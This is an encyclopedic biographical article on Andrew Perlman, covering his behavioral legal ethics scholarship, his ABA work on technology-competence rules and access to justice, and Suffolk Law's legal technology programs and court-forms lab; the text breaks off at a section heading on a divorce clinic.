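# Andrew Perlman: legal ethics scholar and dean of Suffolk University Law School

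## How did Perlman become a legal ethics scholar and a law school dean?

Andrew Perlman is an American scholar of legal ethics and has been dean of Suffolk University Law School in Boston since 1 August 2015. He is known mainly for his part in national efforts to update the legal profession's rules for new technology and for the technology teaching he started at Suffolk. Nearly all the positions listed in the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' short biography, *Andrew M. Perlman*, are in these two areas. He was also among the first legal academics to publish on ChatGPT. Much of his earlier scholarship examines why lawyers break rules they know. The magazine National Jurist put him on its 2026 list of the 25 most influential people in legal education and called him "a driving force in modernizing legal education", according to Suffolk University's *Dean Perlman Returns to National Jurist's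 "Most Influential" List* (2026).

### Legal ethics and the Model Rules

Legal ethics, also called professional responsibility, is the study of how lawyers ought to behave and of the rules that bind them, such as those on keeping clients' secrets, avoiding conflicts of interest and being honest with courts. Luban and Wendel, in *Philosophical Legal Ethics*, date its modern theory to the 1970s and divide it into two waves. First-wave writers drew on moral philosophy and asked what lawyers should do when their role requires something that is wrong by ordinary moral standards. Second-wave writers studied the role of legal representation in a pluralist democracy. Luban and Wendel name behavioral ethics, the study of how people actually make moral choices, as one possible basis for a third wave. Perlman's best-developed work before he turned to AI is in behavioral ethics.

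The written rules start with the American Bar Association (ABA), the national voluntary association of US lawyers. It drafts the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a template that dates from 1983. The ABA cannot license or discipline anyone, and a Model Rule binds lawyers only where a state adopts its own version. Many state high courts and bar associations follow the ABA's lead, according to the introduction to a debate between Swisher and Volokh (2017). Jenoff (2023) writes in *Creating Space for Constructive Dissent in Large Legal Organizations* that all 50 states have adopted the Model Rules in some form.

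Rule 4-5.2 in the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985) repeats the ABA's Rule 5.2, on junior lawyers, word for word except for the number. An official comment below the rule guides how lawyers read it but adds no separate duty. A Missouri lawyer who breaks Rule 4-5.2 answers to the state's authorities, and the ABA has no say in the outcome.

### From Chicago to the deanship

Perlman earned a bachelor's degree from Yale and then a law degree from Harvard in 1996. According to his Suffolk University faculty profile, *Andrew M. Perlman*, he joined the Illinois bar that year, clerked for a federal district judge in Chicago and practiced there as a litigator. He earned a master of laws degree from Columbia in 2001. The earliest article on his list of publications, a critique of legal ethics theory, is from the same year.

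Accounts differ on when Perlman joined Suffolk. When Suffolk University announced his deanship in 2015, it said he had taught professional responsibility, civil procedure and federal courts at the law school for "more than 14 years", which suggests he started in about 2001. A podcast page from the law firm Seyfarth, *Pioneers and Pathfinders* (2024), lists him as a professor there since 2007. The university's count is better evidence because it comes from his employer, was published nine years earlier, and fits the date of his Columbia degree.

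In an early article, *A Bar Against Competition* (2004), Perlman argued that the rules states use to admit lawyers from other states are unconstitutional. *Untangling Ethics Theory from Attorney Conduct Rules* (2005) uses the problem of inadvertent disclosure, in which a lawyer mistakenly sends a confidential document to the other side, to separate theories of the lawyer's role from the rules of conduct. He also wrote a civil procedure casebook with Joseph Glannon and Peter Raven-Hansen. More than 70 law schools had adopted it by 2015, and more than 80 have now, according to his current profile.

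By then he was also established in the field outside Suffolk. In 2014 he chaired the 800-member Professional Responsibility Section of the Association of American Law Schools. He sat on the committee that advises the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court on its conduct rules, and argued before the court on the committee's behalf. He had also served as chief reporter, or lead drafter, of one ABA commission and become vice chair of another.

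Suffolk's trustees considered candidates from across the country and chose Perlman, who was already on the faculty. He succeeded Camille Nelson, who had appointed him the first director of the school's institute on law practice technology. He became dean on 1 August 2015, according to the university's announcement, the ABA Journal's *Dean Watch* and the Association of American Law Schools' database entry *Andrew Perlman*. He still held the post in late August 2026, when the association's *Length of Service* table ranked his 11.08 years ninth among current deanships.

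He is now also the university's Vice President for Academic Innovation. His profile doesn't include a start date. He may have taken the role after January 2024, since the Seyfarth podcast blurb from that month lists him only as dean, but this is weak evidence.

### Why junior lawyers obey

*Unethical Obedience by Subordinate Attorneys* (2007) is about lawyers who carry out unlawful or unethical instructions from someone powerful, such as a senior partner or a rich client. Perlman turned to social psychology to explain this behavior rather than attributing it simply to bad character. Much of the research on conformity and obedience treats context as a primary factor in what people do.

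The best-known experiment in that literature is Stanley Milgram's, run at Yale in the early 1960s and published in 1963. Milgram recruited 40 men for what they believed was a study of memory. A rigged draw made each of them the "teacher", while an actor played the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to give him a shock by pressing the next of 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, but the teachers did not know it. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering. When a teacher balked, the experimenter told him to go on, using up to four set phrases, each firmer than the last. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 men, or 65 percent, went to 450.

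Small changes in the setting changed that number a lot. In a later version, Milgram seated two more actors beside the teacher and had them refuse to continue, and only 4 of 40 participants went to the end. Solomon Asch had found a similar effect in his studies of conformity in the 1950s. When everyone else in the room had just given an obviously wrong answer about the length of lines, people gave the same answer more than a third of the time.

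Perlman claims that lawyers often work in settings that produce high obedience and little resistance. In Jenoff's account of large firms, the partner makes nearly all the decisions, junior associates handle isolated pieces of a case and may have little contact with the client, and an associate who refuses an order can lose the job. Singer (2009) gives an example in *Obedience*, a column for the District of Columbia Bar. A first-year associate finds a letter in which the client admits the other side's main allegation. The partner tells him to withhold it as a privileged communication between lawyer and client, although the client wrote it to a travel agent. When he objects, she tells him she knows where to find other associates. He has been at the firm a few months and she runs the case, so he has some reason to doubt himself even though he is right.

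It is debatable how far the laboratory result applies to a law office. Blass (1999), reviewing the research on Milgram's method, points out that this depends on the kind of authority the experimenter had, because the findings extend only to similar relationships. A partner appears to have expertise, as the experimenter did, and also controls the associate's salary, which should increase obedience. But associates also have a license to lose, more time to think, and a personal duty under the rules. *Wrongful Obedience and the Professional Practice of Law*, which makes the same comparison for new lawyers, puts the share of people who would wrongfully obey at two-thirds. That figure describes one experimental setting, and if context matters as much as Perlman thinks, nobody should expect the same share in a firm. Jenoff concedes that the evidence on how often associates face such orders has so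 far been anecdotal.

Milgram's basic finding has held up better than some of the details. In a milder replication published in 2009, Jerry Burger stopped all participants at 150 volts to limit their distress. Miller's *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram" (Burger, 2009)* describes the obedience rate as comparable to Milgram's. But in another of Burger's conditions, an actor defied the experimenter and obedience did not fall significantly. This casts doubt on the hope that one dissenter in an office will lead others to resist. DICTA, a Tennessee bar magazine, instead advised junior lawyers in 2022 to consult someone outside the situation.

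### The quarrel over Rule 5.2

In 2007, Perlman proposed three legal changes: giving lawyers whistleblower protection, strengthening their duty to report other lawyers' misconduct, and holding juniors more responsible for what happens after they receive an arguably unethical instruction. The last proposal conflicts with Model Rule 5.2. Paragraph (a) makes lawyers responsible for their own conduct even when they act on orders, but paragraph (b) excuses a junior who follows "a supervisory lawyer's reasonable resolution of an arguable question of professional duty".

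Two years later, in *The Silliest Rule of Professional Conduct* (2009), he went further and called for deleting paragraph (b). Part of his argument is that the paragraph hardly ever applies. If the partner's view of the ethical question is unreasonable, the paragraph does not protect the associate. If the question is open and the partner's view is reasonable, neither of them should face discipline, so the associate needs no special defense, a point Singer reports from earlier critics of the rule. Few cases fall between these two. Perlman adds that even where the paragraph might apply, it is hard to see why following unethical instructions should excuse anyone. It also gives junior lawyers a justification for deferring when they should object.

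Defenders of paragraph (b) point to the official comment, which gives the example of two clients whose interests may conflict. Someone in the firm has to decide whether they do, and that authority ordinarily belongs to the supervisor. A junior lawyer who goes along with a reasonable decision should be safe if someone challenges it later. Singer also reports a defense based on the same psychology as Perlman's attack. If people will deny the evidence of their own eyes to agree with a group, it seems harsh to discipline a new lawyer for failing to overrule a partner. Perlman's argument contains a reply, which is that the rule is part of the setting in which the junior decides, so taking away the ready-made excuse changes that setting. It is unclear, though, whether many associates think of paragraph (b) when a partner is shouting at them.

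Jenoff cites Perlman on how narrow the rule is, then proposes the opposite remedy. Under her draft, a junior lawyer who has tried in good faith to raise the concern, both with the senior lawyer and through any channels the firm provides, may escape discipline for then doing as told. She sees the danger of a "superior orders" defense and relies on the duty to speak up first to limit it. The draft could still excuse a lawyer who knows that the act is wrong, protests, and does it anyway.

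Perlman's approach also has a gap, because without the whistleblower protection juniors would take a risk that the law does little to cover. Singer describes a 1998 District of Columbia case, *Wallace v. Skadden, Arps*, in which a junior lawyer claimed that her firm had wrongfully dismissed her for reporting colleagues' misconduct to her superiors. The court rejected her argument that she was carrying out her ethical duty, since the rule she relied on requires reports to the bar and does not cover reports to supervisors. Protection against dismissal would address much of Jenoff's worry without excusing the misconduct, and is probably the strongest of the 2007 proposals. The ABA kept paragraph (b), which was still in the 2020 edition that Jenoff quotes.

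### Partisans who cannot see the line

The 2007 article dealt with pressure from superiors, while *A Behavioral Theory of Legal Ethics* (2015) deals with a pressure that affects anyone who takes a side, including the partner. It opens with a client whose documents will doom the case if the other side obtains them, and who tells the lawyer to use every lawful method to withhold them. Under what ethicists call the dominant view, the lawyer should go as far as the law allows but no further. Critics want the lawyer to weigh justice or morality too.

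Perlman argues that neither camp helps lawyers avoid misconduct, because both assume that a lawyer can see where the line is. Carole Silver, reviewing the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, quotes the assumption he rejects, that lawyers can act as partisans while "actually identifying the line between permissible and impermissible behavior". Lawyers who profess the dominant view often cross the line. So do prosecutors, who regularly fail to hand over material evidence favorable to the defense, although the Constitution requires it. Prosecutors' declared commitment is to justice, so if they fail in the same way, replacing loyalty to the client with a nobler aim will not solve the problem.

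The evidence comes from research on how situations, especially partisanship, distort perception. People tend to read unclear information in favor of what they already want, and then believe they have been objective. In a well-known 1990s experiment by the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues, pairs of participants read the same file on a motorcycle accident in which the injured rider was suing for $100,000. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and each guessed what a judge would award. The plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $18,500 more than the defendants' when participants knew their roles before reading, but only about $7,000 more when they learned their roles afterward. Much of the bias therefore enters while people take in the facts, before they start to argue. Lawyers are exposed to it because they nearly always know which side they are on before they read a client's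 file.

One objection is that lawyers have training that ordinary participants lack, and there is evidence that this training protects against some biases. In one set of experiments on interpreting statutes, cultural values swayed members of the public, and law students only modestly less, but did not affect the answers of judges and practicing lawyers. These results limit any claim that lawyers reason like everyone else. They do not disprove Perlman's argument, because the lawyers in the experiments had no client. Loyalty to a paying side is a different influence from cultural outlook, and the prosecutors and litigators in his examples also had legal training.

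In *A Behavioral Theory of Legal Ethics*, Perlman (2015) wants scholars to account for the limits of human objectivity in their theories of the lawyer's role, much as behavioral economists revised the picture of the rational consumer. He also wants them to apply the revised theories to regulation and teaching. Silver highlights his suggestions for teaching law students, who tend to overestimate how independently they would act, about cognitive bias.

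Besides bias, another possible explanation is that lawyers misunderstand the rules. Before turning to psychology, *Behavioral Legal Ethics Lessons for Corporate Counsel* (Schaefer, 2019) considers lawyers' conscious misconceptions about their duties to a corporate client that may be planning fraud. A lawyer with such a misconception needs a better course on the rules rather than a lesson on bias. The two causes can be hard to separate in practice, because a lawyer who wants to please a client has a motive to misread the rules.

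## What did Perlman do at the American Bar Association?

Perlman helped the ABA revise some of its rules for lawyers as chief reporter of the Commission on Ethics 20/20, his first large job there. Carolyn Lamm appointed the commission in 2009, soon after becoming ABA president, and asked it to deal with ethical problems arising from new technology and globalization, according to ABA Journal's *Ethics 20/20 Eyes Global Change*. One of the co-chairs said early on that the aim was to adapt the rules to a changing world and leave the basics of lawyer ethics alone. Perlman made a similar point in ABA Journal's *Come the Evolution*, saying that technology and globalization were having a revolutionary impact but that the rules "don't need revolutionary changes to adapt".

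### Who decides what becomes a Model Rule

The chief reporter and the other reporters research a problem and write a draft, but they cannot enact it. The commission publishes the draft for comment, then decides whether to file a resolution with the House of Delegates, the ABA's policymaking body, which had 596 members in 2020. If the House votes for the resolution, the text enters the Model Rules, and each state decides whether to adopt it.

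Midway through this process, the ABA (2012) sent out a memo with revised drafts on foreign lawyers working in the United States and asked for comments by 12 October. The commission planned to meet two weeks later to decide whether to take the drafts to the House in February. The memo names Perlman as chief reporter, alongside other legal academics such as W. Bradley Wendel.

When Suffolk University announced Perlman's deanship, it said he had "played a key role in drafting" the amendments. That is fair, since he shares credit with the other reporters for the research and wording, but the commission decided what to propose. For example, ABA Journal's *Summer Job* reported in 2012 that the commission had considered letting nonlawyers own part of a law firm and then shelved the idea.

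The House adopted all six of the commission's main resolutions on 6 August 2012. Perlman posted the news on a legal ethics blog that day, according to *ABA approves changes to the Model Rules* (2012). The House adopted a last group in February 2013, and an ABA committee then began asking the states to adopt the changes, according to ABA Journal's *Ethics 20/20 Commission's last proposals draw little dissent*. In Wisconsin Law Journal's *ABA's 20/20 Commission proposes final changes* (2013), Perlman counted 13 changes to the Model Rules and their comments, plus four free-standing rules.

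Deborah Rhode, a legal ethics scholar at Stanford, thought the commission's work was too modest and lacked innovation. She compared it with reforms abroad that had opened some legal work to nonlawyers and outside investors. The commission had never set out to do that, so it did not fail by its own goals. But Rhode was complaining about the cost of legal help, which better rules on data security do little to reduce.

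### The technology amendments

Model Rule 1.1 requires lawyers to be competent, and what is now Comment 8 to the rule advises them to keep up with changes in the law and its practice. In 2012 the ABA added the words "including the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology" to the comment. Lawyers call what this created the duty of technological competence, although the comment says only that they "should" keep up. A disciplinary authority would have to charge a lawyer under Rule 1.1 itself and use the comment to show what competence now includes.

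Because the comment mentions "benefits" as well as risks, a lawyer can't comply simply by avoiding anything new. A lawyer who bills a client for ten hours of searching that ordinary software does in minutes may have to justify the bill. In a 2015 ethics opinion that cites Comment 8, the State Bar of California told litigators that they must either be competent in e-discovery (the handling of electronic records as evidence) or work with someone who is.

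The amendment to Rule 1.6, on confidentiality, added paragraph (c) to the rule itself. Under it, lawyers "shall" make "reasonable efforts" to prevent accidental or unauthorized disclosure of information about a client's case, and unauthorized access to it. The paragraph therefore covers the sender's side of inadvertent disclosure, the subject of Perlman's 2005 article. Comment 18 lists factors for judging reasonableness, including how sensitive the information is, how likely a leak would be without more protection, and what that protection would cost. Because the test is the lawyer's effort, a leak does not by itself prove a violation.

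Rule 5.3 covers a lawyer's responsibility for the work of people who are not lawyers. Its title used to end in "Nonlawyer Assistants", which suggests secretaries and paralegals. The ABA changed the last word to "Assistance", which also covers outside companies and their services. Under Comment 3, lawyers who use such services should make reasonable efforts to ensure that the provider's work is compatible with the lawyer's own obligations. The effort required depends on the provider's experience and reputation, the kind of service, the contract terms on client information, and the law of the place where the provider does the work. Massachusetts adopted the new title in 2015, according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.3* (2015). Washington State still uses "Assistants", according to Washington State Bar News' *Good Help* (2024), although the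 body of its rule closely follows the ABA's.

Suppose a firm of four divorce lawyers wants to move its files to a cloud storage company. One company offers free accounts, but its terms let employees open customers' files, and its servers are in a country with weak privacy law. A second charges a monthly fee, encrypts the files, promises to report any breach and returns the data when the contract ends. Under Comment 8, someone at the firm has to know enough to ask about these differences, or get help from someone who does. The free account would be hard to defend under Rule 1.6(c), because the files contain bank statements and medical records and the safer service costs little. Comment 3 to Rule 5.3 also weighs against the free company because of its contract terms and location.

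If the firm picks the second company, sets sensible passwords and suffers a break-in anyway, it has probably not violated the rules. The partners probably have violated them if the company reports a breach in March and they do nothing until June. Perlman's *The Legal Ethics of Generative AI* applies the same reasoning to services such as Dropbox and Gmail, and then to AI tools.

Under a "reasonable" standard, a small firm cannot be certain in advance that it has done enough. A rule that named a particular kind of encryption would have given more certainty in 2012 but would probably be out of date by now.

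The usual count of adoptions comes from LawSites, a blog run by the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi. By May 2026, its *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence* listed 40 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. Delaware was first, in January 2013, and Puerto Rico's version took effect in January 2026. Not all used the ABA's wording or method. North Carolina refers to technology "relevant to the lawyer's practice", Montana put the idea in the preamble to its rules, and in New York the state bar association adopted the comment. The ten states not on the list include New Jersey, Georgia and Maryland. The nine-word phrase has been widely accepted, but the count doesn't measure how many lawyers have become more competent.

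### The Commission on the Future of Legal Services

In August 2014 another ABA president, William Hubbard, set up a commission on how the public gets legal help. Judy Perry Martinez chaired it and Perlman was vice chair. Two other law professors, Benjamin Cooper and Renee Knake, were the reporters this time. The ABA's *Report on the Future of Legal Services in the United States* (2016) describes itself as a consensus document with no single author, so it may not reflect Perlman's view on every point.

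The commission held meetings in more than 70 places, received over 250 written comments and ran a national opinion survey. It found that most poor people and a majority of those with moderate incomes do not get the legal help they need. About 63 million Americans, one in five, were poor enough to qualify for legal aid from programs supported by the federally funded Legal Services Corporation. Congress had cut the corporation's budget from $420 million in 2010 to $365 million in 2014. Volunteer work could not fill the gap. Lawyers who did any free work averaged about 70 hours a year, and every lawyer in the country would have to do more than 900 to give some help to each household that needed it.

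In Utah's courts in 2014, 98 percent of defendants in 66,717 debt collection cases had no lawyer, while 96 percent of plaintiffs had one. In 7,770 eviction cases that year, 97 percent of defendants represented themselves.

The best-known number in this debate, 80 percent, is less reliable. In one passage, the commission says that in some jurisdictions more than 80 percent of poor litigants have no lawyer in cases such as evictions and custody disputes. In another, it quotes scholars' estimate that over four-fifths of the legal *needs* of the poor go unmet. These are different quantities, and the commission acknowledged that many of the underlying studies were decades old. People also tend to repeat the figure loosely. For example, LawSites (2020) applied it to people of low and moderate income together.

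Money is only part of the explanation. In a 2014 study that the commission relied on, 46 percent of people with a civil justice problem were likely to deal with it themselves, 16 percent did nothing, and only 16 percent considered a lawyer. Most did not think of the problem as legal. The commission therefore proposed regular "legal checkups", modeled on medical ones, in which a questionnaire helps people notice legal problems before they become urgent.

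The checkups were one of twelve recommendations. The commission also wanted some form of effective help for everyone with an essential civil legal need, more online dispute resolution in the courts, better-funded legal aid and public defenders, and a new ABA center for innovation. Only part of this became ABA policy. In February 2016 the House adopted the commission's model regulatory objectives, a list of aims for courts to consult when they regulate legal services. The Board of Governors approved the center, according to ABA Journal's *ABA commission's recommendations seek to close the access-to-justice gap*. Much of the rest was advice to courts and legislatures, which don't have to follow it.

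### Should people who are not lawyers provide legal services?

The dispute covers both Model Rule 5.4, which bars lawyers from sharing fees or firm ownership with nonlawyers, and state laws on unauthorized practice, which bar nonlawyers from giving legal help themselves.

Most of the comments the commission received on outside ownership of law firms were hostile. Opponents argued that outside owners would push lawyers to put profit ahead of clients. The commission looked at studies from countries that allow outside ownership, including Britain and Australia, and found no evidence of worse ethics or harm to clients. It also found little evidence that outside ownership had made legal help easier to get, and it recommended more study.

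It suggested that courts "examine" new kinds of legal services provider, such as the courthouse navigators who help people without lawyers in New York, and authorize them if they saw fit. It declined to endorse any particular type. Eddie Hartman, co-founder of the online legal forms company LegalZoom, called the recommendations "purely toothless".

Martinez and Perlman (2016), in *ABA Future Panel Chairs Respond to LegalZoom Co-Founder*, replied that the ABA has no authority over state supreme courts and can only make recommendations. They also found it odd to say the commission had shut out innovators, since LegalZoom had sponsored its national summit and LegalZoom's chief executive had spoken there. They are right about the ABA's authority, but that doesn't explain why the commission, which was free to recommend anything, recommended only that courts examine the issue.

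Perlman had already gone further under his own name in *Towards the Law of Legal Services* (Perlman, 2015), which argues that reformers spend too much effort on the "law of lawyering", the rules for lawyers, when they need a broader law covering everyone who provides legal help. He considers even nonlawyer ownership a limited reform, because lawyers would still be the only people giving legal advice. He also thinks it is a mistake to keep trying to define the practice of law, and that regulators should instead ask, for each service, whether someone without a law degree should be allowed to provide it, even if it might count as practicing law.

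He pictures legal needs as a pyramid, an idea he credits to Paula Littlewood of the Washington State Bar Association. At the bottom are routine needs, such as a living will, that people can meet by filling in a form, and he would let anyone publish the forms. As problems get harder, people need providers with more training, and at some point regulation has to begin. Lawyers are at the top. He drafted a rule for software that assembles legal documents, and a state could adopt his draft as a court rule or a statute. His main example of a new profession was Washington's Limited License Legal Technicians. The state's supreme court had authorized them to handle a narrow range of family law work without a law degree. *Towards the Law of Legal Services* presents them as evidence that reform can happen outside the rules for lawyers.

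The most serious objection is that this would create two tiers, with lawyers for people who can pay and someone cheaper for everyone else. Perlman answers that the new providers would be trained and regulated for specific tasks. He also compares the proposal with what poor people have now. He told Fisch in *Dean Perlman Helps Lead Access to Justice Effort* that after decades of volunteer work, legal aid and campaigns for free counsel, "we're falling further and further behind". Laurel Terry, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, agreed, calling the two tiers a second-order problem when so many people get no help at all. This argument is persuasive in the case of someone facing eviction alone, but weaker if legislators treat the cheaper tier as a reason to stop paying for lawyers.

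Terry had a more practical doubt, that there might be too few technicians to make much difference. She also expected technology to do more than Perlman allowed. She was right about the number of technicians. In 2020 the Washington Supreme Court voted to wind down the program, citing its cost and the small number of people interested. The idea of licensing new providers survived, but Washington's program, Perlman's leading example, did not become the model he hoped for.

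### The Center for Innovation and Resolution 115

Perlman was the first chair of the governing council of the ABA Center for Innovation, which grew out of the commission's sixth recommendation. The ABA planned the center as a kind of research and development department for the profession. It would study changes in other countries, develop training for law students and help law firms try new ways of working.

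Its best-known product is Resolution 115, which it brought to the House in February 2020 with four ABA committees. By then Daniel Rodriguez, a former dean of Northwestern's law school, had taken over as chair, but Perlman was one of the resolution's main drafters. The original text encouraged states to consider "regulatory innovations" that might make civil legal services cheaper, better and easier to get, and to collect data on the results. Rodriguez wrote the supporting report, whose examples included new categories of provider and experiments with Rule 5.4.

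The examples drew most of the opposition. A group that included the presidents of six state bars wrote to the House that outside ownership would set legal ethics against investors "often motivated purely by profit", according to Bloomberg Government's *ABA Poised for Heated Fight Over Resolution on Access to Justice* (2020). Stephen Younger of New York, who co-wrote the letter, called the report "a polemic for nonlawyer ownership" and doubted that new ownership rules would do much for access to justice. He also asked what would stop Walmart from selling wills in every town in America, though people who cannot afford a will might welcome that. The Ohio bar's president accepted trained courthouse helpers but wanted a lawyer to supervise them in every case, a requirement Perlman had rejected in his 2015 article.

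After critics called the resolution a camel's nose under the tent, Perlman said, "There is no camel, and there is no tent," according to ABA Journal's *To increase access to justice, jurisdictions should consider rewriting regulations*. He pushed for amendments to win over opponents. The center cut the passages on nonlawyer partnerships and unlicensed providers from the report. The sponsors added a call for free counsel for poor people in cases involving basic needs, and a clause that "nothing in this Resolution should be construed as recommending any changes" to the Model Rules, as quoted in 2Civility's *ABA Votes for Revised Resolution Encouraging Legal Innovation*. The New York State Bar Association dropped its opposition after a weekend of negotiations, according to Nolan (2020), in *NYSBA Plays Key Role in National Access to Justice Measure*, and the resolution passed overwhelmingly.

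Ambrogi thought the changes had muddied a clear resolution, but he still considered it a step forward. Perlman defended the compromise, arguing that it put the ABA on record in favor of experiments just as states were starting them. Utah and Arizona adopted major reforms the same year, but both had been working on them before the vote, so the resolution had little to do with them. The ABA's own position changed very little. In 2022, acting on a proposal from the Illinois bar, the House reaffirmed its opposition to nonlawyer ownership but kept its support for state pilot programs, according to LawSites' *Mixed Messages from the ABA as It Reaffirms Rule Against Nonlawyer Ownership* (2022).

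Perlman later took a smaller ABA role, joining the advisory council of the Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence, which ABA President Mary Smith created in August 2023. A year later the task force published a report on how AI was affecting law practice, the courts, legal education and access to justice. The ABA's standing committee on ethics, a separate body, issued the association's formal ethics opinion on generative AI in July 2024.

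## What has Perlman built at Suffolk Law?

Most of what Perlman has built at Suffolk belongs to a group of programs the school calls Legal Innovation and Technology (LIT). The first was the Institute on Law Practice Technology and Innovation, which opened in 2013, two years before he became dean. The others are a concentration for law students, a lab that builds software for courts, a master's degree and a clinic for divorcing couples.

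### Who founded the technology programs?

Suffolk has published two accounts of who founded the institute. Its 2026 announcement of the National Jurist list repeats the magazine's statement that Perlman founded the school's technology hub. In 2015, however, Suffolk said that the institute was established by Camille Nelson, the dean who made Perlman its first director. The 2015 account is more specific and dates from only two years after the event. It also fits Perlman's own title for himself, "founding director", which need not mean founder.

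He has a stronger claim to credit for the concentration, a set of elective courses within the law degree. According to the 2015 announcement, he conceived and directed it. The school's alumni magazine from that spring (Suffolk University Law School, 2015) credits Nelson with having "spearheaded" the technology program as a whole. Both accounts could be right, since a professor can design a curriculum that a dean then has to support and fund.

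In an early course, Lawyering in an Age of Smart Machines, students wrote their own legal software. One designed an app that produces the formal complaint a Massachusetts consumer needs to send about a defective product. Another, Courtney Burgess, worked as a paralegal at a law firm and kept making mistakes when she cut and pasted from old documents. She automated a standard complaint for car accident cases, and said her new skills helped her get a job as an associate at the firm. The course was still running in 2023, taught by Quinten Steenhuis, a former legal aid lawyer and software developer, according to Suffolk LIT Lab's *Lawyering in the Age of Smart Machines* (2023).

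The master's degree is an LL.M., which people usually take after a first law degree. Suffolk calls it the first in its field with a STEM designation, meaning it counts as a science and technology degree. The designation matters mainly to foreign graduates, because US immigration rules have let those with STEM degrees stay and work for longer.

Other people now run the programs. Dyane O'Leary, a professor of legal writing, leads the concentration and directs what is now the Legal Innovation & Technology Center. Steenhuis and David Colarusso run the lab.

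### Why teach lawyers to be efficient?

Perlman (2019) explained the thinking behind the programs in *The Public's Unmet Need for Legal Services*, published in *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. He argues that, besides running free clinics, law schools can teach lawyers to work more efficiently, reduce the debt that keeps graduates from serving people of modest means, and study new ways of providing legal help.

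For more than a century, American law schools have taught students to read court opinions, find the rules and apply them to new facts. Clinics add practical skills such as negotiation, but most still teach what Perlman calls a "bespoke" model, in which each client gets tailored help that is slow and expensive. He wants students to learn project management, data analysis and software that assembles documents.

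His most impressive example is A2J Author, which another school, Chicago-Kent College of Law, helped create in the early 2000s. It is a tool for making online "guided interviews", in which someone without a lawyer answers simple questions and gets a completed legal form. By 2018, more than 3 million people had used one of these interviews.

Perlman is less hopeful about reducing law school debt. He compares a graduate who borrowed $130,000 for law school, about the average at private schools, with one who borrowed $30,000. At 6 percent interest over 20 years, the second pays about $8,600 less a year, or 18 percent of a typical junior lawyer's take-home pay. He doubts that most of this money would reach clients. Large firms set their fees and policies on free work regardless of what their lawyers owe, and many lawyers in small firms would need the savings themselves. A legal aid office can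 hire only as many lawyers as its funding allows.

He expects efficiency to lower prices by much more than 18 percent, but he doesn't give an estimate. He doubts debt relief would lower prices because lawyers might keep what they save on loans. The same could happen with savings from faster software, unless competition forces prices down. Perlman admits that much of the need would remain even if every lawyer became far more efficient, and he thinks his 2015 proposal to open legal work to other providers might do the most good.

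Suffolk's Accelerator to Practice program, which began under Nelson, was meant to make this kind of work pay. Over three years, students learned to choose clients, set fees and manage cases, spending the last year in a law practice inside the school. In 2015 six students worked there, mostly on cases in which the losing side pays the winner's lawyer, such as housing and consumer disputes. They were writing an app to screen new clients, because a firm earns nothing from interviewing people whose cases it turns down. The practice also relied on donations, so it couldn't prove that such a firm would survive on fees alone.

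### The LIT Lab and its court forms

The lab opened in 2017. Suffolk University's *Dean Andrew Perlman Named to Most-Influential List* credits Perlman, as dean, with establishing it. Its students act as technology consultants to outside clients such as nonprofits, public defenders and district attorneys. Some become fellows in one of the school's ordinary clinics, where they handle cases and look for ways to serve clients better. Steenhuis and Colarusso (2021) write in *Digital Curb Cuts* that they want students to understand the technology that the students and their clients will encounter, and that the lab has never tried to turn law students into software engineers.

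Learned Hands, an early project with Stanford, trained AI to recognize legal issues in ordinary people's questions, according to Suffolk University's *Innovative Approaches to Addressing the Justice Gap* (2019). The lab's largest project began in March 2020, when the pandemic closed courthouses to the public. Ralph Gants, chief justice of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, asked the state's lawyers for help, and Perlman asked the school's technology staff for ideas. Steenhuis had already built an online tool for tenants facing eviction, but it had taken about a year and $100,000 in staff time. The lab needed to automate about 30 emergency court procedures much faster.

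It did so by dividing the work among about 200 people on five continents. Someone labels each blank on the paper form with a standard name. Software turns the labels into a first draft of an interview, reusing questions the team has already written in plain language. A legal expert then checks the questions and their order, and an editor simplifies the wording. The results are on the website Court Forms Online.

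One of its tools helps tenants who face eviction within 48 hours ask an appeals judge to stop it. Before the pandemic, tenants who lost in housing court had to travel to Boston to appeal or file online. The clinic that helped with these appeals was open only two hours a week, on Wednesdays. At other times, clerks gave people a legal pad and told them roughly what to write, a court official named Tuttle recalls in Government Technology's *How Tech Court Teamed Up to Fight Evictions via Smartphone*.

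A tenant can complete the guided interview on a phone. Each answer determines which question comes next. If she wants the court to waive its fees, the software adds up her income and compares the total with the federal poverty level. It then puts her answers into the right blanks on the form. She checks the form, signs on the screen and sends it to the court with one click. The Boston Bar Association's *Expanding Access to Justice with Online Tools* describes the site as a "rules-based expert system", meaning it follows steps people wrote in advance and doesn't compose legal arguments as a chatbot would.

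Tuttle remembers a tenant who used the tool while a constable was removing her furniture. The eviction started at 9:30 a.m., her motion arrived at about 9:45, and a judge had ordered a stop by 10:00. The constable had to carry her things back inside.

Filing the forms was harder to automate than completing them. At first the site emailed completed forms to clerks, who had to open each one and enter the case by hand. This extra work kept the lab from offering electronic delivery for many of the most heavily used forms. The lab later added direct electronic filing for some of them, which saves clerks about 20 data entry steps per filing, and in 2023 it launched a filing system for several states.

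More than 33,000 litigants used the students' tools in 2025, by Suffolk University's count. Students were working with courts and legal aid groups in ten states, and the lab had brought in $2.6 million in grants. Suffolk University's *Suffolk Law Leads Effort to Increase Court Access During Pandemic* (2020) reported more than 10,000 completed forms in a year. Use has probably grown, but the two figures measure different things, since a person can use a tool without finishing the form.

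Neither figure shows whether people did better in court than they would have with paper forms. Finding out would require comparing users with similar litigants who did not use the tool. In his 2019 article, Perlman asks law professors for research on outcomes. Tuttle's praise comes from outside Suffolk, but he helped to create the tool. A study of similar guided forms for family law in Ontario found that they made the process significantly less complex for people without lawyers, though parts of it were still hard. That makes the lab's claims more plausible, but the study did not test them.

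### The divorce clinic

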